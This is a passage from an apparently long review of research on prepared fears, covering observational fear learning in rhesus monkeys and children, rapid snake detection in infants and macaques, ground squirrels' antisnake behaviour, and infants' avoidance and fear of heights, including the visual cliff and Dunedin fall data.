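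The same reasoning made Garcia and Koelling's rat experiment persuasive, but the monkey result is less complete. The rats' preference reversed when the outcome changed, whereas the monkeys learned equally well about flowers and snakes when the outcome was food. The food experiment also did not include the crocodile and the rabbit, so the rabbit may have been a poor signal for any outcome.

In an earlier experiment, from 1987, observer monkeys watched a model react fearfully to snakes and flowers presented together. The observers had no obvious way to tell which had caused the alarm. When they later saw each alone, they feared the snakes but not the flowers.

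### Other explanations of the monkey results

The experiments come close to testing narrow priors against general uncertainty aversion, because snakes and flowers were equally new to the monkeys. If the monkeys had been wary only of things whose consequences they didn't know, watching a frightened monkey should have taught them to fear either one. They also hesitated little at the new objects before training, but this is weaker evidence against general caution, since weeks of practice with the blocks had taught them that things in the box were harmless.

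The evidence covers very few kinds of object. The feared objects in the 1989 experiments were both reptiles, and the crocodile may have worked only because it looks something like a snake. Cook and Mineka acknowledged that they could not tell whether wild-reared monkeys fear lizards and crocodiles in their own right or because their fear of snakes generalises. They suggested testing turtles, which have never preyed on monkeys, and testing primates that evolved where there were no dangerous snakes. They also had little direct evidence that snakes or crocodiles had preyed on rhesus monkeys, though India has many venomous snakes. The experiments used groups of about ten monkeys from a single laboratory, and all the groups watched the same two models.

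Using toys helps narrow down what the monkeys were responding to. Some researchers have proposed that people fear animals that are slimy, fast or unpredictable. A rubber snake lying in a box is none of these, so its shape or markings must have been enough. The experiments do not show whether monkeys inherit something like a complete picture of a snake or react to a simpler feature.

Davey, who proposed the expectancy account of human conditioning, raised a different objection in 1995. All the footage of fear came from monkeys looking at snakes. Vervet monkeys respond differently to different predators, and if rhesus monkeys do too, the observers may have recognised the fear as a reaction to a snake and so not connected it with a flower. Mineka and Cook replied that nobody has found such a signalling system in rhesus monkeys. The crocodile experiment also counts against Davey's objection,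 because its tapes used the same kind of footage. A signal that meant only "snake" should not have made monkeys afraid of a crocodile, unless they saw the crocodile as a kind of snake.

Selective sensitisation could also explain the result: the monkeys may have been slightly wary of reptiles from the start, and seeing a terrified model may have heightened that wariness. The first test could have missed it, because a slightly uneasy monkey might still reach for food. Cook and Mineka thought their crocodile experiment ruled this out, because the rabbit group saw the same terror and the same crocodile but did not come to fear the crocodile. But those monkeys also saw the model behave calmly near the crocodile, which may have cancelled any sensitisation. Lovibond made much the same objection to the safe pictures in human experiments. A better control would show monkeys a model terrified of a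 rabbit, with no crocodile on the tape, and then test them with a crocodile. Even if sensitisation does explain the result, the result points to a narrow prior, since culture cannot have made these monkeys wary of reptiles.

### Learning not to fear snakes

Watching a calm monkey can also prevent a fear of snakes. In 1986 Mineka and Cook let some laboratory-reared monkeys watch another monkey behave calmly with snakes before they saw a frightened one. These monkeys later acquired less fear than usual, or none (Albert, Benke and Melzig, 2026, *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations*). This effect is called immunisation. Monkeys that had been exposed to snakes beforehand without a calm model still became afraid (Coelho, Polák and colleagues, 2021, *Fear inoculation among snake experts*). If monkeys feared snakes mainly because snakes were unfamiliar,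 exposure alone should have given them some protection.

A similar effect occurs in children, though familiarity seems to help them too. Askew, Reynolds and colleagues (2015), in *Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling*, tested children aged 7 to 10 with photographs of unfamiliar Australian marsupials. First seeing an animal with a positive model, or just seeing the animal, reduced the fear that children later learned from frightened faces. Reading a leaflet did not reduce it, whether the leaflet gave harmless facts about the animals or explained that people are sometimes afraid of things that are not dangerous.

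Immunisation may not protect adults from learning fear through their own bad experiences. Albert and colleagues divided 74 participants into three groups. One group watched a man stay calm when a device made it hard for him to breathe, another watched a man become frightened, and the third saw only an empty chair. All three groups then learned to fear a shape that signalled the same breathing difficulty for themselves. In an exploratory analysis, the signal increased startle responses only in the group that had watched the frightened man. Because the signals were plain shapes, the experiment tests how people learn from others but not whether snakes are special.

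People with long experience of snakes tend to fear them less. In Thailand, Coelho and colleagues gave a 12-item questionnaire on fear of snakes to 14 snake experts, who handled venomous species daily, 28 firemen who removed snakes from houses, and 71 students. The average scores were 0.4 for the experts, 3.2 for the firemen and 4.4 for the students. No experts, 2 firemen and 15 students reached the cut-off for a possible phobia.

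More surprisingly, the 19 people who had been bitten averaged only 0.6, against 4.2 for those who had never been bitten. This does not show that bites reduce fear, because the bitten participants had far more experience with snakes, people who are terrified of snakes seldom choose to work with them, and the groups differed in age and sex. In a study of Igbo people in Nigeria that Coelho and colleagues cite, people who encountered snakes often tended to fear them less, but those who had been bitten were more likely to kill them. Safe experience may well reduce a prepared fear, but a survey like this cannot show how much of the difference is due to such experience.

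### Children who watch frightened faces

Several studies have found that children don't learn to fear snakes from others more easily than they learn to fear flowers, although they should if people share the readiness of rhesus monkeys. Askew, Dunne and colleagues (2013), in *Stimulus fear-relevance and the vicarious learning pathway to childhood fears*, showed children aged 6 to 11 pictures of an unfamiliar animal or plant together with frightened faces, and told them that the faces showed how people had reacted to meeting it. Each child also saw a second animal or plant without faces. The children answered questions such as whether they would be happy to find one in their garden, which gave a fear score from 0 to 4.

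In the first experiment, with 64 children, the average score rose from 1.48 to 2.14 for things shown with frightened faces and from 1.42 to 1.69 for things shown alone. The effect of the faces was about the same for flowers as for marsupials, and a second experiment found no difference between marsupials and unusual caterpillars. A third experiment compared marsupials, snakes and worms. Worms produced less learning on some measures, but snakes had no advantage over marsupials.

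Dunne, Reynolds and Askew (2017), in *Stimulus fear relevance and the speed, magnitude, and robustness*, ran three experiments with 290 children to see whether snakes had an advantage in how quickly children learned fear or how long it lasted. Some children saw each animal or flower with a frightened face once, and others saw the pairing 10 or 30 times. Children learned no faster about marsupials than about flowers, and a single pairing worked about as well as 30. Fear of marsupials was no more resistant to extinction over three weeks than fear of flowers, and fear of snakes was neither stronger nor more lasting than fear of marsupials.

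These experiments are larger than the monkey ones, but they produced much milder fear. The children mostly reported what they thought they would feel or do, and a child who sees a frightened face next to a flower can reason that the flower might be poisonous. The children also started with higher fear scores for snakes than for marsupials, though most still had room to increase their ratings. A 2008 study of toddlers by Dubi and colleagues is harder to discount because the researchers observed the toddlers' own behaviour. The toddlers watched a parent react negatively to a rubber snake or spider, or to a rubber flower or mushroom, and they too showed no difference in learned fear or avoidance between the two kinds of object.

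In 1978 Hygge and Ohman had adult volunteers watch an accomplice pretend to be intensely afraid. The volunteers at first learned similar responses to pictures of snakes, spiders and rats and to pictures of mushrooms, berries and flowers. The responses to mushrooms, berries and flowers extinguished immediately, but those to the animals did not. Culture could explain this difference in adults as easily as evolution could.

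Askew and colleagues suggest that children bypass preparedness when they learn about threats from adults. This would be useful to a species whose dangers, such as poisonous plants and fire, vary from place to place. It would also mean that the narrow prior found in rhesus monkeys hardly limits what a frightened parent can teach a child to fear.

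## Fast detection of snakes by infants, adults and monkeys

Frightened parents may be able to teach children to fear flowers as easily as snakes, but children could still notice snakes faster. The anthropologist Lynne Isbell has argued since 2006 that primates in general notice snakes quickly because snakes have preyed on them for tens of millions of years. According to her snake detection theory, natural selection favoured primates that saw snakes in time to avoid them, which helped to shape primate vision.

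In UC Davis' *Why Do We Fear Snakes?*, Isbell proposes that early primates were active at night but rested by day in sunlit trees, where better eyesight could reveal a constrictor. In her account, venomous snakes appeared later and drove further changes in the ancestors of monkeys, apes and humans. She points out that primates in Africa and Asia, where cobras live, have some resistance to cobra venom, whereas those in Madagascar and South America have none. This suggests that snakes killed primates often enough to affect their evolution, but it doesn't suggest that snakes affected their eyesight.

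Visual information takes two main routes through the primate brain. One runs through the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, to the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, and lets an animal react to an object before becoming aware of it. This is the disputed shortcut in Ohman and Mineka's fear module. The other route runs through the lateral geniculate nucleus and is slightly slower, but supports conscious recognition. Isbell thinks snakes contributed to the expansion of both routes. Her most specific prediction is that two regions of the pulvinar found only in primates contain neurons that respond especially to snakes.

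### Recordings from the monkey pulvinar

*Pulvinar neurons reveal neurobiological evidence of past selection for rapid detection* (Van Le, Isbell and colleagues, 2013) tested this prediction in two Japanese macaques that had probably never met a snake. The monkeys pressed a button for juice when a new picture replaced a repeated one, while electrodes recorded single neurons in the pulvinar. The 16 pictures comprised four each of snakes, monkey faces, monkey hands and simple shapes such as a star. Of 745 neurons, 105 responded to at least one picture, and the researchers tested 91 of those with the full set.

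| Pictures that produced a neuron's largest response | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Snakes | 37 | 41% |
| Monkey faces | 26 | 29% |
| Monkey hands | 17 | 19% |
| Simple shapes | 11 | 12% |

Snakes' lead over faces in these counts is not statistically reliable. But snakes produced the strongest responses when averaged over all 91 neurons, and also the fastest. Among the quicker neurons, firing rose about 55 milliseconds after a snake appeared, sooner than for any other kind of picture, including angry faces.

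The team also recorded how 20 of the neurons responded to altered snake pictures. The neurons responded as strongly to blurred snakes as to the originals. They responded less when a picture kept only its fine detail, or when the researchers cut it into 64 pieces and shuffled them. The neurons therefore seem to respond more to a snake's overall shape than to the texture of its skin. In a follow-up study, *Monkey Pulvinar Neurons Fire Differentially to Snake Postures*, pulvinar neurons responded more strongly to snakes making open-mouthed threats than to snakes in other postures.

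The main weakness of the 2013 experiment is that snakes were the only whole animals pictured, so neurons tuned to animals in general, or to anything long and curved, could have produced the same result. Later recordings from the amygdala used pictures that included carnivores and birds of prey, and snakes and monkey faces still produced stronger and faster responses than the other pictures.

It is also unclear where the pulvinar neurons get their information. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* notes that the pulvinar receives dense connections from the visual cortex, which may have recognised the snakes first. Van Le and colleagues accept this explanation for the slower neurons, which took about a quarter of a second to respond, but attribute the fast responses to the direct route.

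Lesion studies give more direct evidence that the route matters. In an experiment that Van Le and colleagues cite, infant capuchin monkeys with lesions of the superior colliculus kept reaching for food beside a model snake, while monkeys given sham surgery avoided it. The route also responds to threats other than snakes. According to *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates*, a review of this research, mice use the same pathway to freeze or flee when a dark shape looms overhead like a bird of prey.

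### Searching for a snake among flowers

Most of the behavioural evidence comes from visual search tasks, in which a person looks for one kind of picture among several of another. In *Human Young Children as well as Adults Demonstrate ‘Superior’ Rapid Snake Detection*, Masataka, Hayakawa and Kawai (2010) showed 54 children and 20 adults a grid of nine black-and-white photographs on a touch screen. In one block of trials, participants had to touch the only snake among eight flowers, and in the other, the only flower among eight snakes. Half the snakes lay stretched out at rest, and half were coiled with the head raised to strike. The table gives the average time to touch the target, in seconds.

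| Age | Flower | Any snake | Resting snake | Striking snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.28 | 2.74 | 2.93 | 2.45 |
| 4 years | 3.23 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 2.32 |
| Adults | 1.38 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

All three age groups found snakes faster than flowers, and striking snakes faster than resting ones. The parents said their children had never seen a snake, a toy snake or a picture of one, though that must be hard for a parent of a four-year-old to know.

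Someone looking for a flower among eight snakes may be slow because the snakes hold attention, not because flowers are hard to find. Masataka and colleagues also point out that snakes share one basic shape while flowers have many, so a child told to find a snake has a clearer idea of what to look for.

Comparisons with other animals remove some of this difficulty. LoBue and DeLoache (2008), in *Detecting the Snake in the Grass*, found that preschool children and adults also detected snakes faster than frogs and caterpillars. According to The Psychologist, the children did so even though many of their parents said the children had no experience of snakes. Frynta, Elmi and colleagues (2023), in *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?*, cite experiments in which American children aged 2 to 5 and Indian children aged 3 to 8 responded faster to snakes than to lizards. Adults also find guns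 and syringes quickly in such searches, so these results don't show that fast detection is unique to ancestral threats.

### What infants look at

Infants can't search on instruction, so researchers measure where they look. In LoBue and DeLoache's *Superior detection of threat-relevant stimuli in infancy* (2010), infants aged 8 to 14 months saw pairs of pictures side by side. They turned faster towards snakes than towards flowers, and faster towards angry faces than towards happy ones.

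*Developmental differences in infants' attention* extended the age range to 4–24 months and replaced the flowers with frogs. The infants looked first at the snake more often than at the frog. When a small target then replaced one of the pictures, they looked at it faster if it appeared where the snake had been. Age made no significant difference, which suggests that the bias does not build up gradually as infants learn about snakes. In *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain*, infants aged 7 to 10 months watched flickering sequences of animal pictures while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Snakes produced larger responses than frogs or caterpillars, especially over the visual cortex at the back of the head.

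*Itsy Bitsy Spider…* measured arousal, through pupil size, instead of gaze. Pupils also widen in dim light, so the researchers matched each snake with a fish and each spider with a flower for colour, brightness and size. Six-month-olds saw each picture for five seconds while sitting on a parent's lap. The parents wore opaque glasses so that they could not react to the pictures. In the first study, 16 infants saw all four kinds of picture. In the second, 16 infants saw only snakes and another 16 saw only fish.

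| Comparison | Average widening of the pupils |
|---|---|
| First study, spiders and flowers | 0.14 mm and 0.03 mm |
| First study, snakes and fish | 0.16 mm and 0.16 mm |
| Second study, snakes and fish | 0.29 mm and 0.17 mm |

The spider result is clear, but flowers are a poor comparison because they are not animals. For snakes, one test showed no effect and the other gave a p-value of 0.04. The researchers suggest that in the first study the infants' arousal at snakes may have spread to the similar-looking fish. If so, the response to fish should have been lower in the second study, where the infants who saw fish had not seen snakes. But it was practically the same, and only the response to snakes changed. With 16 infants in each group, that change could easily be due to chance. In a 2018 commentary, Wolfgang Denzer also disputed two premises of *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*: that spiders and snakes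 were a threat to early humans, and that pupils widen specifically in response to fear or negative things.

### Attention without fear

Vanessa LoBue, who ran many of the looking studies, does not think they show that infants fear snakes. Child and Family Blog's *Fear of spiders, snakes & strangers come from parents, not evolution* summarises a stricter test for fear that she and Karen Adolph proposed in 2019. To count as fear, a reaction should include a negative emotion and at least one other response, such as avoidance or a faster heartbeat, and it should grow as the threat grows.

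Turning quickly towards a snake does not meet this test, and neither do widened pupils alone. In one experiment, seven-month-olds' pupils widened more at happy faces than at fearful ones when the faces appeared very briefly. LoBue et al. (2020) warn more generally that researchers who rely on a single measure may misread what infants are doing.

In 2016 Thrasher and LoBue tested more directly whether infants fear snakes. Infants aged 6 to 9 months watched videos of moving snakes or elephants while hearing a happy or a fearful voice, and the researchers measured their heart rate and how strongly they blinked when startled. Fear normally strengthens the startle response, but the infants startled less during the snake videos than during the elephant videos, especially with the fearful voice. During the snake videos, their hearts also beat more slowly with the fearful voice than with the happy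 one, which is more typical of attention than of fear. According to Penn State's *Fear, Anxiety, and Stress*, the infants also startled sooner during the snake videos, which Thrasher and LoBue took as a sign of faster detection. But the snakes and elephants differed in colour and brightness, which may explain part of the results.

Toddlers are not especially afraid of live snakes either, at least when the snakes are in cages. In an experiment from *Young children's interest in live animals*, 38 children aged 18 to 36 months could play with four toys or approach a fish, a hamster, a tarantula and an orange and black kingsnake. The children interacted more with the animals than with the toys, as did their parents, who joined in after five minutes. BPS Research Digest (2013) reports that both children and parents were slightly cautious with the snake and the spider, and attributes this to an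 evolved fear. But the children may have picked up the caution from their parents, and a cage makes a tarantula much less threatening.

Preparedness theory is only the claim that some fears are easy to learn, so infants' lack of fear does not refute it. Early attention to snakes might give children more chances to learn about them. But the evidence that infants connect snakes with other people's fear is mixed. In one study, only girls made the connection, and in another, infants made it only when the snakes were moving. In a third, nine-month-olds paid more attention to spiders when the spiders appeared with fearful faces, but they looked more at snakes than at fish whatever expression they saw, so infants may simply find snakes interesting.

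### Coils, scales and lizards

Snakes may also attract attention because of some simple feature that other things share. Lizards are a useful comparison because they have scales and a long body but no coils. *Re-examining our evolutionary propensities toward snakes* tested 137 Chinese children aged 5 and 6 with both animals in an inattentional-blindness task, in which something unexpected appears while people are busy with something else. The children noticed snakes no more often than lizards, and they looked at the lizards sooner. The earlier finding that adults noticed an unexpected spider far more often than a housefly came from the same kind of task, but a lizard looks much more like a snake than a housefly looks like a spider.

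This result seems to conflict with the search experiments in which children responded faster to snakes than to lizards. The instructions may explain the difference. Children in a search task know that a snake may appear, whereas in the newer study the snake was unexpected. Frynta and colleagues cite an experiment in which a curving body helped people detect snakes mainly when they knew a snake might be present, or when something else had already frightened them. If this explanation is right, quick detection depends partly on expectation and would help least when someone comes across a snake unexpectedly.

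Snake skin can also attract attention when the snake's shape isn't visible. *Snake scales, partial exposure, and the Snake Detection Theory* (Van Strien and Isbell, 2017) reports recordings of electrical activity from the scalps of people viewing close-ups of snake skin, lizard skin and bird plumage. An early brain response linked to attention, 225 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, was largest for snake skin, followed by lizard skin. Frynta and colleagues describe a study in which infants aged 7 to 15 months poked more at plastic cylinders with a snake-scale pattern than at plain cylinders or ones with geometric shapes. Wild vervet monkeys can recognise a snake from a small piece of its skin.

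Scales can't explain the pulvinar recordings, in which blurring the images had no effect and shuffling their pieces weakened the response. People and monkeys probably use several cues, any of which could mislead them. A detector for curves would also respond to a hose, and one for scales would respond to a lizard. The prior would still have a narrow origin, because selection by snakes would have produced it, but it would detect snakes imprecisely.

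Adults' fear of snakes also follows appearance more closely than danger. Frynta and colleagues asked people in Somaliland, where deadly snakes are common, and in the Czech Republic to rank pictures of 48 species by how much fear they caused. Both groups ranked vipers as the most frightening, and body width was the best predictor of fear. Cobras and mambas, which are slimmer but can also kill, ranked lower. Local experience does not easily explain the agreement between the two countries, though both groups may just find thick snakes more alarming.

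### Ground squirrels that no longer meet rattlesnakes

California ground squirrels show how specific an inherited recognition system can be. Rattlesnakes and gopher snakes have hunted them for thousands of years, and adult squirrels defend themselves by kicking sand at the snake and waving their tails. For *Individual variation in the antisnake behavior of California ground squirrels (Spermophilus beecheyi)*, Coss and Biardi (1997) caught 40 adults at five sites with many snakes and 40 at five sites where snakes were rare or absent. The ancestors of the squirrels at some of the sites with few or no snakes may have lived without snakes for 300,000 years. Each squirrel spent five minutes with a caged rattlesnake and five minutes with a caged gopher snake, five days apart and in either order.

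All 80 squirrels treated the snakes as dangerous. They stretched out low, bristled their tails and became jumpy. The populations from sites with few snakes had low resistance to rattlesnake venom, so recognition of snakes seems to have outlasted this physical defence. Squirrels from these sites behaved in ways less well suited to snakes, as they were more agitated than squirrels from snake-rich sites yet spent more time within striking range of the gopher snake.

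Unlike wild-caught adults, squirrel pups born in the laboratory have had no chance to learn about snakes. Yet they recognise a gopher snake by sight at 40 or 41 days old, the first day they can see patterns. When Coss and Biardi showed ten laboratory-reared juveniles a gopher snake and a cat, the juveniles waved their tails only at the snake. Young squirrels are also cautious with long sticks, so their innate recognition of snakes is imprecise.

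Goldthwaite, Coss and Owings (1990), in *Evolutionary Dissipation of an Antisnake System*, tested whether snakes alarm squirrels only because they are strange. They compared a gopher snake with another novelty, a rat inside a slowly moving nylon bag. California squirrels with no experience of snakes waved their tails only at the snake. In an artificial burrow, where the rat moved freely, they harassed the snake more than twice as much as the rat. General uncertainty aversion would not predict this difference. But above ground, the California squirrels kept further from both the snake and the bag than Arctic ground squirrels did, so they may also have a more general caution.

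The Arctic squirrels, whose ancestors had lived without snakes for about three million years, did not distinguish the snake from the rat in either setting. They approached more closely above ground, and the snake struck them more often. The two species may differ for other reasons, but the contrast suggests squirrels eventually lose the defence when there are no snakes. Coss and Biardi suggest that recognition persists for so long partly because squirrels use some of the same visual processing for other tasks that still matter for survival.

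## Avoidance and fear of heights

Heights are the other standard example of an ancestral threat. As in research on squirrels and snakes, researchers have asked whether young animals avoid a drop the first time they encounter one. With human infants, they have also had to ask whether an infant who stops at an edge is afraid of it.

### The visual cliff

The psychologists Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk described the best-known test in *The "Visual Cliff"* (1960). Their apparatus was a large table with a transparent top. A patterned surface lay just beneath the top on the shallow side and far below it on the deep side, about 1.2 metres down in later versions. An animal could therefore see a drop but could not fall.

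According to Simply Psychology's *Visual Cliff Experiment (Gibson & Walk, 1960)*, Gibson and Walk tested 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months, whose mothers called them from each side in turn. Feminist Voices' *Eleanor J Gibson* reports that only three of the 27 infants who left the centre of the table crawled onto the deep side. Poulton and Menzies (2002) note in *Non-associative fear acquisition* that no chick, lamb or young goat ever stepped onto the deep side, even at one day old.

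Gibson and Walk concluded that the avoidance was innate. That is reasonable for chicks and lambs, since a day-old animal has had little chance to fall. The infants are weaker evidence, because they had to crawl to take part, and many had probably been crawling for weeks. Kittens reared in the dark also walked repeatedly onto the deep side when Gibson and Walk tested them in the light. Gibson's former students Adolph and Schmuckler write in *How we know what babies know* that by the 2000s she had come to believe that infants learn to avoid a precipice.

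### Seeing depth and being wary of it

Infants need more than depth perception to avoid a drop. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with six-month-olds who could not yet crawl. When an experimenter lowered them towards the shallow side of a visual cliff, they stretched out their arms to meet the surface. They did not do this over the deep side, so they could evidently tell the two apart, yet they landed happily on their bellies there. Mothers consistently report that new crawlers will plunge off a bed or a staircase if nobody stops them, but start avoiding the edge within two to four weeks.

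Falls don't seem to explain why infants become wary of heights, because infants who have fallen more are at most slightly more cautious. Their mothers' frightened expressions probably don't explain it either, since infants start using other people's expressions as a guide only after they have become wary of heights.

Practice at moving around is a better predictor. In an earlier report, *Early Experience and Emotional Development*, Joseph Campos and colleagues compared infants of the same age and found that wariness depended on how much the infants had moved about by themselves. They also found that practice in a wheeled walker produced wariness, and that one infant with an orthopaedic disability showed none while he could not move around on his own.

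Campos and Bennett Bertenthal proposed an explanation based on balance. As a person moves forward, the surroundings stream past at the edges of vision, and the brain uses this to sense the body's own movement, an ability called visual proprioception. Infants who are carried learn little from the streaming because they may be facing any direction. Infants who crawl usually look where they are going, so the streaming matches their movement and they come to rely on it for balance. At the edge of a drop, the nearest visible surfaces are suddenly far away and hardly appear to move. The infant loses information it has learned to depend on and feels unsteady.

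Audun Dahl, Campos and colleagues tested this in *The Epigenesis of Wariness of Heights* (2013). They measured visual proprioception in a "moving room", a small enclosure whose side walls slide while the infant sits still. Sensors under the seat recorded how closely the infant's body swayed with the walls. In one study of 27 nine-month-old crawlers, the infants who swayed most with the walls were the most likely to avoid the deep side of a visual cliff. Swaying did not predict avoidance of the shallow side.

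In the other study, an experiment, researchers randomly assigned infants who could not yet crawl either to drive a small powered cart by pulling a joystick or to serve as controls. About a dozen seven-month-olds drove the carts, according to NSF's *No fear of falling*. Because the infants couldn't crawl, the researchers lowered them towards the deep and shallow sides of the visual cliff and measured their heart rate. The drivers' hearts sped up more over the deep side than over the shallow side, and the difference was larger than in the control group. The drivers also responded more to the moving walls than the controls did, and only the drivers with this stronger response showed the heart-rate effect.

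Random assignment makes it likely that driving caused the wariness, though the groups were small. The evidence for the proposed mechanism is less direct, because the researchers randomised driving rather than visual proprioception. Anderson and colleagues describe an unfinished study that comes closer to testing it. They built a corridor over the deep side of a visual cliff, with either plain or boldly patterned walls. The patterned walls supply the missing visual motion without making the floor look more solid. In preliminary results, experienced crawlers were more willing to cross between the patterned walls. If the explanation is right, infants are responding to a loss of balance. Campos says that their wariness has less to do with heights than with balance.

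### Real drops without glass

A visual cliff has drawbacks as a test of judgement because the drop is usually the same for every infant, and solid glass supports any infant who makes a mistake. In *Cliff or Step?*, Kretch and Adolph (2012) used a real drop-off of adjustable height, with an experimenter ready to catch any infant who fell.

The study compared three groups, each with fewer than 20 infants: 12-month-old experienced crawlers, 12-month-olds who had only just started to walk, and 18-month-old experienced walkers. *Decisions at the Brink*, a later study with the same kinds of infant, explains how researchers raise or lower the drop from trial to trial to find each infant's limit, the largest drop it can manage in its usual posture. Finding individual limits matters because a drop that one infant can manage may be far too large for another. Among 12-month-old crawlers, the limit ranged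 from 6 to 23 cm.

The experienced crawlers refused drops beyond their ability. The new walkers, who were the same age, repeatedly stepped over the edge. They did so on about half the trials with a 90 cm drop, which was taller than they were. The experienced walkers refused to walk over risky drops but often found another way down, such as backing over the edge feet first.

Both groups of 12-month-olds could presumably see depth equally well, and the new walkers had usually crawled before they walked. The new walkers seem to have learned what they could do while crawling, and had to learn it again for walking. If crawling had taught them to fear heights, that fear should have stopped them when they began to walk. The experienced walkers' behaviour also fits the learning explanation, because someone who is simply afraid of a drop should back away from it, not look for a better way down.

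Infants who walk early may be bolder than those still crawling at the same age, which weakens the comparison. However, Adolph (2000) had already found that infants learn about drops separately for sitting, crawling, moving sideways along furniture, and walking, which boldness does not easily explain. In SRCD's press release for *Cliff or Step?*, one of the two researchers suggests that other knowledge that looks general in infancy may be just as closely tied to particular motor skills.

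### Whether infants at the edge are afraid

Karen Adolph, Kari Kretch and Vanessa LoBue argue in *Fear of Heights in Infants?* that psychologists have confused avoidance with fear, much as others have confused fear with attention in studies of infants and snakes. They say infants stop at a high drop because they perceive affordances. An affordance is a relation between a person (their body and skills) and the surroundings that makes an action possible or impossible. Crawling down a 15 cm drop, for example, is possible for one infant but not for another.

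Infants' behaviour at the edge of a drop suggests that they are not afraid of it. Adolph and Schmuckler report that infants spend most of their time near the edge, whether or not they eventually go over, and that their expressions there are neutral or positive. Frightened infants would be more likely to stay away.

*Toddlers are afraid of falling but not of heights* (Jarrett, 2013) describes a study that supports the same conclusion. Kretch and Adolph asked 37 infants aged 14 months to cross bridges of different widths over a drop of either 17 cm or 71 cm. The infants hesitated more at narrower bridges, but the depth of the drop made no difference. They could tell the two depths apart, because those who refused a narrow bridge would climb down into the shallow gap but not the deep one. By LoBue and Adolph's criteria, fear should grow with the threat, but the infants' hesitation grew with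 the chance of falling and not with the distance they would fall.

Mice meet that criterion better. In *A non-image-forming visual circuit mediates the innate fear of heights*, mice on a raised platform began to tremble noticeably at a height of about 10 cm, and their overall fear increased with height up to about 20 cm. In the dark, the platform's height did not affect their behaviour. So the infant results do not show that fear of heights is absent in other young or inexperienced mammals.

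Researchers who think human infants are wary of heights also have better evidence than avoidance. Anderson and colleagues report that before infants begin to move about, their heart rate falls when an experimenter lowers them over the deep side, which is typical of attention. After they begin to move about, it rises instead. By 11 months they also show distress on their faces, and they stiffen and resist with their arms when someone pushes them onto the deep side. An infant who was only judging that it could not climb down would have no need to react in these ways.

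Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between these tests. Adolph's infants choose whether to go over the edge, while Campos's infants are lowered or pushed. Gibson and Walk saw the same contrast in lambs and young goats, which calmly peered over the edge when left alone but froze with their front legs rigid when placed on the deep side. Infants may therefore be able to fear a drop even if fear is not what stops them at the edge.

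Neither account easily explains all the results. The ability account has trouble explaining why the cart drivers' hearts sped up over the deep side, since these infants could not crawl and had learned nothing about which drops they could crawl down. The new walkers are a problem for the balance account, because months of crawling should have taught them to rely on visual motion and so made them unsteady at the edge. Defenders of the balance account would probably have to say that infants learn to rely on visual motion again when they stand up.

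### Childhood falls and later fear

Huppert, Wuehr and Brandt (2020), in *Acrophobia and visual height intolerance*, report that 28% of adults and 34% of children aged 8 to 10 have experienced at least some distress at heights. Acrophobia, a phobia of heights, is the severe form. An obvious explanation for the distress is that these people once had a bad fall, which conditioned them to fear heights.

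The Dunedin study has followed about 1,000 people born in one New Zealand city in 1972–73, so researchers could use it to test this without relying on adults' memories. In *Evidence for a non-associative model of the acquisition of a fear*, Poulton, Davies and colleagues (1998) used parents' reports of falls, collected when the children were 3, 5, 7 and 9, and checked them against hospital records where they could. They counted only falls that caused a fracture, dislocation, laceration or head injury. The participants answered questions about fear of heights at 11 and 18.

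| Age at serious fall | Age when asked about fear | Afraid, among those who fell | Afraid, among those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 11 | 2 of 49 (4.1%) | 50 of 703 (7.1%) |
| Under 5 | 18 | 4 of 55 (7.3%) | 95 of 820 (11.6%) |
| 5 to 9 | 11 | 4 of 54 (7.4%) | 48 of 713 (6.7%) |
| 5 to 9 | 18 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 102 of 789 (12.9%) |

Conditioning predicts that people who have fallen will be more afraid of heights, but none of the comparisons shows a reliable increase in fear. In the last comparison, those who fell were significantly less likely to be afraid. Only one of the 60 who fell feared heights, compared with about eight expected at the rate in the rest of the cohort.

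Poulton and colleagues suggest that a fall might protect children against fear, or that fearless children climb higher and so have more serious falls. The second explanation seems more natural, but one case where eight would be expected is weak evidence for either. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted only severe fear. They also stress that nobody who had a serious fall before the age of nine had a height phobia at 18. But only 13 of the 936 people questioned had such a phobia, so fewer than one would be expected among the 60 who had fallen in any case.

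### The non-associative account

These results became a main support for the non-associative account of fear, which Ross Menzies and J. C. Clarke had proposed a few years earlier. Seligman held that evolution made some fears easy to learn. On the non-associative account, most members of a species fear certain ancestral threats from the first encounter, without learning that they lead to harm. Children then lose these fears through safe experience. The fear persists as a phobia in those who had too little safe experience or who get used to things slowly, and severe stress can bring an old fear back.

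Poulton and Menzies review several findings that fit this account. Of 148 patients at a clinic for height phobia, only 11% had a history that clearly involved direct conditioning, while 56% fell into categories that did not involve it, such as having always been afraid. Fear of dentists, which evolution could not have shaped, followed a different pattern in Dunedin. People with more tooth decay by age 15, and so presumably more unpleasant treatment, were almost five times as likely to fear dentists at 18. Stress at 15 was associated with developing a fear of heights between 11 and 18, but not with developing a fear of dentists in those years.

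Critics have pointed out that much of this evidence consists of failures to find past learning. *The etiology of specific fears and phobias in children* (2002) objects that a missing record of learning does not show that no learning took place. Many of the studies also rely on adults' memories of childhood, a criticism Chin (2008) takes up in *The Reliability of Retrospective Methods for Exploring Onset of Height Fear*. The Dunedin study avoids this problem, but it counted only serious falls. A child could also learn to fear heights from a near miss, a frightened parent or a fall after the age of nine. Poulton and Menzies themselves acknowledge that modern theories of conditioning require only the expectation of a harmful event, not the event itself.

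Trauma may also matter more in severe cases. In a survey of people with height intolerance, 13% said it first appeared in a situation that could be called traumatic, such as nearly falling off a roof. According to *Visual height intolerance and acrophobia*, this kind of onset was significantly more common among people with acrophobia than among those with milder symptoms. These reports also depend on memory, but here what people remember supports conditioning.

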